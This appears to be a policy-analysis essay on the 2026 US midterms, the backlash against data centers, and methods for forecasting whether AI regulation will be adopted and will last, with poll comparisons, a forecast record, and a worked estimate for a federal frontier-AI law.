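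Many people underestimated the opposition to data centers, which had surprised professionals well outside the AI industry even before the vote. In August, *The year tech started losing* (Weigel, 2026) cited an analysis of why the backlash had caught both parties off guard.

But these measures are weaker evidence about AI regulation than the result of 46 out of 47 suggests. About 260,000 people voted on them, often in places where opponents had already organized, so the result is not an estimate of what would happen in a randomly chosen town. Banning a data center also doesn't restrict what an AI model may do, though it can still affect the industry a great deal. Hashim reports a Goldman Sachs warning that short-term moratoriums could affect about 45% of the data center capacity planned in the United States.

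### How 0.5% and 56% can both be right

Industry groups and safety groups argued all autumn about whether AI mattered to voters, and each side could cite a poll. Hashim and colleagues collected several polls before the election, and Lundry and Mills add others.

| Poll | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York Times/Siena | Most important issue, free choice | Under 0.5% named AI or data centers |
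| Cygnal, a Republican firm | What drove the vote | 1% chose AI |
| Reuters/Ipsos | Most important problem facing the country | 3% chose AI |
| TrueDot, paid for by OpenAI | Most important issue in the vote | 3% chose data centers |
| AP Voter Poll | Importance of AI data centers | About 25% said "crucial" |
| NBC exit poll | Importance of AI and data centers | 56% said crucial or major |

Polls that allow only one top issue leave out people's other concerns. Someone who cares most about grocery prices and almost as much about a data center next door is counted only under grocery prices. An open-ended question is even stricter, because respondents have to think of AI without being prompted.

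The NBC exit poll let voters call any number of issues a crucial or major factor. Government corruption was one for 90% of voters, the cost of living for 89%, the war in Iran for 74%, immigration enforcement for 73%, and AI and data centers for 56%. These figures add up to 382%, so the average voter called nearly four of the five issues crucial or major. AI and data centers ranked lowest of the five, though 56% is high for a subject that hardly came up in earlier elections. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) said a majority called data centers "a top issue", which is a stronger claim than the question supports.

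TrueDot measured the effect of wording by splitting its sample at random. It asked one half how much candidates' positions on data centers had influenced their vote, and 57% answered "a lot" or "some". It first asked the other half whether those positions had influenced their vote at all, and asked how much only if they said yes. In that half, 33% said data centers had influenced them. OpenAI paid for the survey, but the 24-point gap is hard to attribute to the sponsor because both versions ran in the same poll in the same week.

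None of these questions measures how many people voted differently because of AI. A lifelong Democrat who disliked a local data center could truthfully call it a crucial factor and still have voted the same way without it. But an issue that shifts 2% of voters can decide a close race even if it is no voter's top concern. Carson made a version of this argument before the election, saying that politics is about bringing together small groups of voters with intense views.

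Campaign messaging is useful evidence because campaigns can lose elections by misjudging voters. Hashim and colleagues found that Democrats' official messaging mentioned AI or data centers in almost half of the key battleground races. Technology and AI ranked sixth among topics in Democratic advertising. Much of that material was about electricity bills and tax breaks. Lundry calls the midterms an affordability election and argues that data centers were the part of the problem that people could see and vote against. That explanation fits the polls better than the idea that voters had adopted the AI safety groups' concerns.

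### The forecasts side by side

Adding a few predictions from the privacy campaigns makes the record somewhat less dependent on one election. The last column shows whether each forecast underestimated or overestimated resistance to industry.

| Date | Forecast | Outcome | Assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2013 | Jan Albrecht feared the European Parliament would only weaken privacy law | It passed a stronger text in 2014 | Too low |
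| July 2023 | Etienne Wery expected the EU's top court to annul the new data agreement | A lower court upheld it, and an appeal is pending | Too high so far |
| 2024 | The forum writer would have expected SB 1047 to die in committee | It passed, then Newsom vetoed it | Too low, but right about the veto's result |
| November 2025 | Chamber of Progress saw "tech optimism" winning elections | Democrats campaigned against technology companies | Too low |
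| November 2025 | Fortune expected AI infrastructure to matter in politics | Voters rejected data centers in 40 of 41 measures | Right |
| November 2025 | Semafor expected a revolt in both parties | Congress again left out the ban on state laws | Right |
| Late 2025 | Operatives ranked Leading the Future among three major forces | Bores lost, but the network then retreated | Partly right |
| Mid-2026 | Hashim expected GAAIA to go nowhere | Not law by early December | Right |
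| June 2026 | Kovacevich doubted that AI was a top priority for voters | At most 3% put it first in the polls | Right |
| September 2026 | Cobun Zweifel-Keegan saw almost no chance of a federal privacy law that year | None by early December | Right |

Three of the ten predictions underestimated advocates and one overestimated them. Of the five correct predictions, two expected opposition to industry and three expected advocates or their issues to have little success. The errors lean slightly toward underestimation, but ten predictions selected because they were published can't establish a tendency. None included a percentage, so it is also impossible to tell whether the forecasters were overconfident.

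Hardly any of the forecasts came from industry. Albrecht was one of the advocates' own allies, and the forum writer had no stated connection to a company. Only two forecasts clearly came from industry, both from the Chamber of Progress, which was wrong in November 2025 and right in June 2026. In the same June interview, Kovacevich thought Democrats would probably take Congress and pass AI regulation with Republican support, whatever the super PACs did, so he did not believe that industry always wins.

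### Why some observers expected too little

The operatives who ranked Leading the Future among the major forces seem to have been misled by counting its money before the other side had raised any. Money was still relevant, since the industry's opponents ended up spending $44.4 million to its $27.9 million, and someone who had correctly predicted both budgets would not have expected industry to dominate. Baumgartner's team found that opposing sides' resources tend to rise together, and that happened here. Kovacevich argues that Leading the Future was itself a response to Anthropic's involvement in state laws.

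Short horizons explain the errors about California better than those about the midterms. An observer who stopped following AI safety bills after the 2024 veto would have missed SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later. In 2025 he also vetoed the first No Robo Bosses Act and a bill on children's chatbots, but California enacted laws on both subjects in 2026. A veto seems to be a poor sign that a proposal has permanently failed, perhaps because a vetoed bill has already won majorities in both chambers.

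These three cases are easy to remember because the bills came back. Governors veto many bills that nobody hears of again, and defeats in a legislature can be permanent, as with the proposal for a federal Consumer Protection Agency, which never recovered from its defeat in 1978. All three California bills also went to the same governor, who had labor unions to please and possibly a presidential campaign ahead of him.

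Another possibility is that people in the industry talk mostly to each other. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen told Sledge that the companies "underestimated how much the public despises the data center buildout". Claypool is an opponent, but the surveys of political insiders, who tend to assume the public agrees with them, make his claim plausible. After the vote, *Tech Industry in Denial That the Midterms Show Everyone Hates Them* (Landymore, 2026) described technology insiders who still refused to see the results as a repudiation.

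Insularity can't be the whole explanation, though. Both political parties failed to anticipate the anger about data centers, even though politicians regularly talk to voters. The surprise that hurt Brockman most came from OpenAI's own employees, whom he could have asked. Some of the insiders in Landymore's account may have been right to resist the broadest reading of the election, given how few voters considered AI their top issue.

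### How far the claim of underestimation holds

The people who ran the AI industry's main political fund expected to frighten candidates away from regulation in 2026, but many candidates campaigned on it instead. According to Stan, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

They mainly underestimated public anger, their own employees and rival donors. Advocates contributed to all three, but they did not cause the rise in electricity bills or the size of the Democratic wave. The midterms are also poor evidence of advocates' influence, because a wave that elected candidates on both sides of the AI debate would have hidden almost any effect.

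Industry observers may regularly underestimate advocates, but this is unproven. Observers have been fairly good at predicting whether a bill would become law in a given year, partly because most bills fail. They seem to be worse at predicting whether the demands in a failed bill will return and succeed later, though the evidence for that is mostly from California.

Observers who expect advocates to win can also be wrong. One of them, Hashim, predicted the day after the election that Congress would pass a strong AI law in the first few months of 2027, with mandatory testing and approval of the most powerful models. Readers will soon be able to check this forecast.

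## How to forecast advocacy when planning for AI

Most AI bills fail in any given year, but a company building a data center or a foundation funding a campaign needs to know the chance that a rule passes at some point in the next several years and then lasts. Simple arithmetic gives a first estimate, and the record of past campaigns suggests how to correct it.

### Repeated attempts

Suppose a campaign has the same chance, p, of winning every year, regardless of what happened before. It fails in all of n years with probability (1 − p)^n, so its chance of winning at least once is

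1 − (1 − p)^n

If the campaign has a 10% chance of winning each year, it has a 41% chance of winning within five years and a 65% chance within ten. An analyst who correctly judges the proposal unlikely to pass in any given year should still expect it to pass within the decade.

The formula assumes the forecaster knows p, but nobody does. Some proposals have a real chance every year, while others have almost none, perhaps because a committee chair will never allow a vote. Each defeat makes it more likely that the proposal is one with almost no chance.

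Statisticians often describe uncertainty about a probability with a beta distribution, written Beta(a, b). Its average is a / (a + b), and the forecaster adds one to a after each success and one to b after each failure. Starting with Beta(1, 4) is roughly like having already seen one success and four failures, so the expected yearly chance of success starts at 20%. After five more failures, the distribution becomes Beta(1, 9) and the expected chance falls to 10%.

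This uncertainty also lowers a forecast made before any failures. Under Beta(1, 4), the chance of failing in the first year is 4/5. After each further failure, the chance of failing the next year rises to 5/6, 6/7, 7/8 and then 8/9. The chance of failing in all five years is the product of these, 4/9, so the chance of at least one success is 5/9.

| | Yearly chance known to be 20% | Beta(1, 4) |
|---|---|---|
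| Success within five years | 67% | 56% |
| Success within ten years | 89% | 71% |
| Expected chance in year six, after five failures | 20% | 10% |
| Success in the next five years, after five failures | 67% | 36% |

The true decline may be steeper. Among Baumgartner's 98 issues, the rate of change fell from 31% in the first Congress to 15% in the second. Under a beta distribution with a = 1, it would have fallen from 31% to only about 23%. Real issues probably differ from one another more than that distribution allows.

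A scandal, a new majority or a new governor can also raise the chance and make past failures a poor guide, and the forecaster should then start again with a higher estimate. A governor's veto of a bill that passed both chambers should lower the estimate less than a bill's death without a hearing. Counting the veto as half a failure would lower a 20% estimate to 18%, compared with 17% for a full failure, though nobody has tested that weighting.

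It is better to count attempts by the occasions when Congress could realistically act, such as each year's defense bill, than by the number of bills introduced. Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, wrote in September that members had introduced dozens of AI bills in both chambers. Those bills compete for the same votes and floor time, so they amount to far fewer than dozens of independent attempts.

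### From adoption to a lasting rule

Adoption is only one of the four tests of lasting influence, so the forecaster has to multiply it by three more probabilities:

chance of a lasting rule = A × T × E × S

A is the chance that the rule is adopted, T the chance that its text is strong if it is adopted, E the chance that someone enforces a strong rule, and S the chance that an enforced rule survives a serious attack. If A is 56%, from Beta(1, 4), and T, E and S are 50%, 60% and 60%, the chance of a lasting rule is A × T × E × S, or about 10%.

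All four numbers have to describe the same bill. A forecaster can easily estimate A and S for a mild bill, which companies would tolerate and nobody would bother to attack once it became law, and then combine them with a high T that belongs to a much stricter bill. The Colorado and New York City laws suggest that a stricter law is more likely to come under attack.

### Which features should change the estimate

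A campaign's features can justify raising or lowering the starting estimate, but the evidence is stronger for some features than for others. In the table, "fair" means that a systematic sample of issues supports the feature, "weak" means that the support comes mainly from theory, self-reports or well-known cases, and "conflicting" means that some evidence supports the feature and some contradicts it.

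| Feature | Main evidence | Rating | Stage it probably affects |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-level government allies | The side with more of them usually won in the 98 US issues | Fair, but allies may choose likely winners | Adoption, enforcement |
| Diverse coalition | An advantage on high-attention issues among 50 in Europe | Fair on prominent issues, weak on others | Adoption |
| Money | The richer side won about half the time, but statistical models suggest a moderate advantage | Conflicting | Adoption |
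| Several venues | Lobbyists' reports of their own success, and privacy cases | Weak | Adoption, survival |
| Ready text | The GDPR, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and SB 53, all cases known for succeeding | Weak | Adoption, text |
| Right to sue | Illinois had earlier and more numerous cases, but Texas got a larger settlement without one | Conflicting | Helps enforcement, may hurt adoption |
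| Lasting funds | Olson's theory, and the fight over Colorado's rules after the law passed | Weak | Enforcement, survival |
| Salience | Almost no correlation with change in the 98 issues, and business both won and lost prominent fights | Conflicting | Adoption, text |

A reasonable rule of thumb is that support from top officials doubles the odds and their opposition halves them, which would move a 20% chance to 33% or 11%. A feature with weak evidence might move the same estimate by two or three percentage points. The features also overlap, since a group with money can lobby in more venues and attract more allies. Raising the estimate separately for each one would count the same advantage several times.

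Long-term funding may deserve more weight than its rating suggests. Drutman (2010), in *Lobbying Yields Nothing?*, argues from the 98 issues that even the cleverest lobbyists don't know which issues will move or when, so winning takes patience and enough resources to be ready. He also thinks that joining a fight at all is expensive. Comparing richer and poorer sides would miss that effect, because it leaves out groups that couldn't afford to take part. But the study didn't compare patient groups with impatient ones, so the advantage of patience is only a plausible reading of its results.

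Attention to AI was very high in September 2026, when some House Democrats asked the speaker to delay a recess until Congress passed AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*. Congress had passed none of the main proposals by early December. One reason such attention may not last, discussed in Fortune (2026), is what Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an "availability cascade", in which a belief comes to seem more plausible because people keep hearing it. A concern that spreads this way could also fade quickly, so a forecaster might raise the estimate for the coming year but not for the next ten years.

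### An illustration: a federal law on frontier AI by the end of 2028

The forecast below is about whether the United States will enact a statute by December 31, 2028 that imposes safety duties on developers of frontier AI (the most capable models) and penalizes developers who violate those duties. An executive order or a voluntary agreement wouldn't count. The inputs are judgments chosen to illustrate the method, and readers who disagree with them can substitute their own.

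In December 2026 Democrats were about to take control of both houses of Congress. President Trump's term runs until January 2029, so until then a bill needs either his signature or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to become law. Hashim and Irwin wrote in October that even a Democratic Congress would pass no AI legislation without some Republican votes.

Preemption of state laws is the main obstacle, so it makes sense to build the forecast around it:

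- There is a 50% chance that enough members of both parties agree on how far the law should override state laws.
- If they agree, there is a 70% chance that a law follows in time.
- If they don't, there is a 10% chance, perhaps because a serious incident forces Congress to act.

The chance of adoption is then 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.1, or 40%.

There are good arguments for putting the probability above or below 50%. Brett Guthrie, the Republican who chaired the House committee responsible, partly endorsed the FRONTIER Act in October and said he supported a kill switch for AI models that "go rogue". But Hashim and Irwin report that many Democrats considered the bill a nonstarter because of preemption, and that party leaders resented Trahan for going over their heads. Senator Maria Cantwell, who was in line to chair the Commerce Committee if Democrats won the Senate, published a framework that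 called for "constant oversight" of frontier models and did not discuss preemption. Disputes over preemption also helped sink two federal privacy bills.

The 70% allows for a veto and for Congress running out of time. The Trump administration has asked for a federal law of some kind, and in Baumgartner's sample, policy changed on more than half of the issues where an administration wanted change. If the administration were only defending the status quo, 70% would be too high, because administrations in the sample that did so nearly always succeeded.

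Much also depends on why Republicans think they lost. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributes the Democrats' victories at least partly to voters' anxiety about AI and technology. Republicans who believe this have more reason to reach a deal before the 2028 election than those who blame the war or the cost of living.

For the later stages, suppose there is a 60% chance that the law requires more than the states already do, for example by letting the government stop a release. Governors and legislators removed the most expensive duties from earlier state bills, but Democrats would struggle to defend a federal law that was weaker than the state laws it replaced. With a 70% chance of enforcement and a 65% chance of surviving a later attack, the chance of a lasting rule is 0.40 × 0.60 × 0.70 × 0.65, or about 11%.

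| Input | Starting value | Values tried | Chance of adoption | Chance of a lasting rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parties agree on preemption | 50% | 30% to 70% | 28% to 52% | 8% to 14% |
| Law follows if they agree | 70% | 50% to 90% | 30% to 50% | 8% to 14% |
| Law follows if they don't | 10% | 2% to 20% | 36% to 45% | 10% to 12% |
| Text is strong | 60% | 40% to 80% | 40% | 7% to 15% |
| Someone enforces it | 70% | 50% to 90% | 40% | 8% to 14% |
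| It survives an attack | 65% | 45% to 85% | 40% | 8% to 14% |
| All inputs together | | Lowest to highest | 16% to 69% | 1% to 42% |

The result looks fairly stable when one input changes at a time, but it ranges from 1% to 42% when all of them change together. The wide range is more realistic because a person who is too optimistic about one stage is often too optimistic about the others.

Hashim forecasts a strong law within the first few months of 2027, which is much bolder than the illustration's 24% chance of one by the end of 2028. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, is more cautious than Hashim and expects the patchwork of state laws to continue, but allows that the election could bring a federal standard.

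Advocates would not deserve credit for the whole 11%, since the incidents of 2026 might have led to a law without them. If the chance of adoption without advocacy groups were 30% and the chance of a strong text 45%, the chance of a lasting rule would be about 6%. The groups' influence would therefore be about five percentage points.

The better new evidence distinguishes bills that pass from bills that fail, the more it should change the forecast. Suppose 90% of the bills that become law first win support from both parties in committee, and 30% of the bills that fail do too. Winning that support would then triple a bill's odds of becoming law, raising a 40% chance to 67%. The odds don't rise further because some bills with that support still fail, as the 2022 privacy bill did after a nearly unanimous committee vote.

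### What AI companies tell investors

Companies rarely publish forecasts of how successful advocates will be, but US law requires them to describe the main risks to their business before they first sell shares to the public. Anthropic's prospectus became public on October 26, 2026. It devotes about 94 of its roughly 300 pages to risks, according to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) puts that section at 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's prospectus.

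Anthropic tells investors that its advocacy is a risk. In *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety*, Stanciuc (2026) quotes the company's warning that its public positions on regulation and safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". The company thinks officials might investigate it, apply rules to it selectively, or treat it worse in decisions about government contracts and staff visas. It also lists the FTC's inquiry and the possible return of export controls.

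Lansing (2026), in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*, also quotes Anthropic as saying that it expects to keep supporting political organizations, that the rules it wants could slow its growth relative to competitors, and that regulators have used its disclosures as a basis for closer scrutiny. Such scrutiny is useful to advocates who accept a transparency law as a first step, because they can use what companies disclose to argue for stricter rules. It also gives companies a reason to disclose as little as the law allows.

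Other companies have written about public opposition differently. Gizmodo looked at the prospectus SpaceX published earlier in 2026, in which AI was arguably the main source of future revenue. SpaceX warned that its Grok chatbot's ability to create exploitative images might cause a backlash among users or advertisers, but it did not appear to list philosophical opposition to AI as a risk. SpaceX may have underestimated that opposition, or considered it and decided it wouldn't affect the business much.

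These filings can't show whether the industry underestimates advocates. Companies don't attach probabilities to the risks they list, and they have a legal reason to list nearly everything that could go wrong, because investors can sue over omissions. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026) calls such documents mostly repetitious boilerplate, though he thinks some parts matter. A forecaster will learn more by comparing one company's filings over several years to see whether it has gone from writing that critics "could" affect its business to writing that they have.

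A company's actions often show what it expects better than its statements do. Lansing cites a Politico report that in October Anthropic was quietly promoting its own bill in Congress. The bill would let the government block a model that posed an imminent risk of killing more than 50 people. A company that thought no law could pass would have little reason to write one. But Anthropic may also want such a law for its own sake, so the bill is only weak evidence that it expects advocates to succeed.

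### Using the forecast

People planning around AI need different probabilities from the same forecast. A compliance manager needs to know how likely a law is to be adopted, since the company has to obey it even if a court strikes it down five years later. Suppose preparing for audits costs $2 million now or $10 million in a rush after a law passes. Preparing now makes sense if the chance of adoption is above 20%. Someone choosing a site for a data center that will operate for 20 years should care more about whether a rule survives.

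With so much uncertainty, a company should plan for several outcomes. In the illustration, the chance of a strong federal law is 24%, of a mild one 16%, and of none 60%, in which case states would keep writing their own rules. The company also needs a plan for sudden action by the president without a legislative vote, which a forecast about Congress leaves out. For example, Nolan recounts that in February 2026 Trump said he had directed every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company refused to allow its use for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons.

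Negotiation can benefit both sides while a proposal's text can still change, as it did for companies that faced California's privacy ballot measure. But an agreement with one group doesn't bind the others. After OpenAI reached a deal with Common Sense Media on children's chatbots, EPIC's coalition campaigned against the deal. A company should find out which other groups could block a deal before making concessions.

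After a bill is defeated, forecasters can learn from what the person who blocked it does next. Newsom appointed experts after vetoing SB 1047, and their advice later made it hard for him to veto SB 53. The trend in votes also matters. House support for the proposed Consumer Protection Agency fell at every vote, so a forecaster should have given another attempt in 1979 a low chance of passing. Karam Kang found that policies that fail in one Congress do poorly in later ones, which is a good reason not to expect every defeated bill to return. A planner could reasonably watch a defeated bill for one more full session, then drop it unless someone reintroduces it.

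Funders need to estimate how much a grant would change the chance of a lasting rule. Because the probabilities multiply, an extra percentage point adds most at the least likely stage, which is adoption in this illustration. But a grant that raised the chance of adoption from 40% to 42% would add only about half a point to the chance of a lasting rule, while one that raised the chance of enforcement from 70% to 80% would add about one and a half. The second grant could easily be cheaper, since fewer donors want to pay for comments on draft regulations.

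Officials can use the same numbers to decide when to hire. If an agency waits for a law to pass before recruiting people who can evaluate AI models, it may have none when the duties start, and forecasters should then lower their enforcement estimate. State officials shouldn't postpone their own rules merely because a federal law might replace them, since there is a 60% chance that no such law will pass by the end of 2028.

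Researchers could do the most to improve these forecasts by recording probabilities before each vote. They can score a forecast by squaring its distance from the outcome, which counts as 1 if the law passes and 0 if it doesn't. A 40% forecast scores 0.16 if the law fails and 0.36 if it passes, and a lower average is better. If observers gave 100 bills an average chance of 8% and 12 passed, the gap could easily be luck, so it would take several hundred bills to detect underestimation of that size.

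### Is advocacy too slow for AI?

Advocates may need ten years to win a rule and defend it, and AI could change too quickly for that timeline. According to Nolan, Anthropic told investors that its models write a large and growing share of its code and do more and more of its research. Mowshowitz describes using AI to improve AI as the company's core business plan. If that plan succeeds within two or three years, audits that a law first requires in 2028 could come after the most important decisions.

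A forecaster can include this in the calculation. Let q be the yearly chance that progress makes a planned rule irrelevant, and T the number of years before the rule takes effect. The chance that it still matters when it starts is

(1 − q)^T

If q is 20%, a rule that starts in four years has a 41% chance of still mattering, and one that starts in two years has a 64% chance. An advocate who expects rapid progress should therefore give up a lot of detail for an earlier start date. The ten-year figures above are also nearly useless to someone who thinks q is that high.

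But advocacy can also work quickly. Opponents of the proposed 2025 ban on state AI laws defeated it less than two months after the House passed it. Fortune reports that local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 data center projects, worth about $130 billion, in the first quarter of 2026. That summer, the governors of Texas and Pennsylvania, who had welcomed the industry, moved to pause or restrict data centers. Stopping a law or a construction project, as these campaigns did, is usually quicker than building a system of audits.

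Fast progress can also make a law more likely by causing incidents that frighten legislators, so a forecast that assumes faster progress should adjust its political assumptions too. Fast progress may also make a timely law more valuable, because a binding law is one of the few ways to make competitors slow down together. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic would accept outside evaluators on its own but would slow development only if the rest of the industry did too.

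The objection does hold for plans that depend on slow rule-making, such as the EU's postponed high-risk rules, because models may change a lot before the rules apply. Advocates who expect rapid progress have good reason to prefer duties that apply on a fixed date even if an agency hasn't finished writing the details.

### Could forecasts help companies neutralize critics?

A company that learns which advocates are likely to win can bargain with them, but it can also fund friendlier groups, promote a weak law first, or make its critics spend their money on lawyers. Virginia's privacy law began as a draft from an Amazon lobbyist, and OpenAI sent subpoenas to groups that had criticized it. If a table shows that a campaign depends on lasting funds, an opponent can use it to decide where to attack.

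Some critics think a company can weaken rules most effectively while appearing to support them. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *What could be more topical on the EAF*, alleges that Anthropic publicly favors strong oversight while resisting particular provisions, including enforcement before any harm occurs, independent agencies and protections for whistleblowers. Lansing similarly complains that Anthropic opposed SB 1047 and endorsed the much weaker SB 53. After Wiener amended SB 1047, however, Anthropic did not endorse it but told Newsom that its benefits probably outweighed its costs.

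Large companies already pay lobbyists and pollsters for private forecasts, so withholding forecasts from the public would mostly hurt small advocacy groups and state officials. A group can also use the same table to protect itself, for example by finding a second major funder before a fight begins. Still, it seems wise to publish forecasts about rules but be more careful with details about organizations. Planners can prepare for a 40% chance of a federal law without knowing which nonprofit would collapse if it lost one donor or one lawyer.
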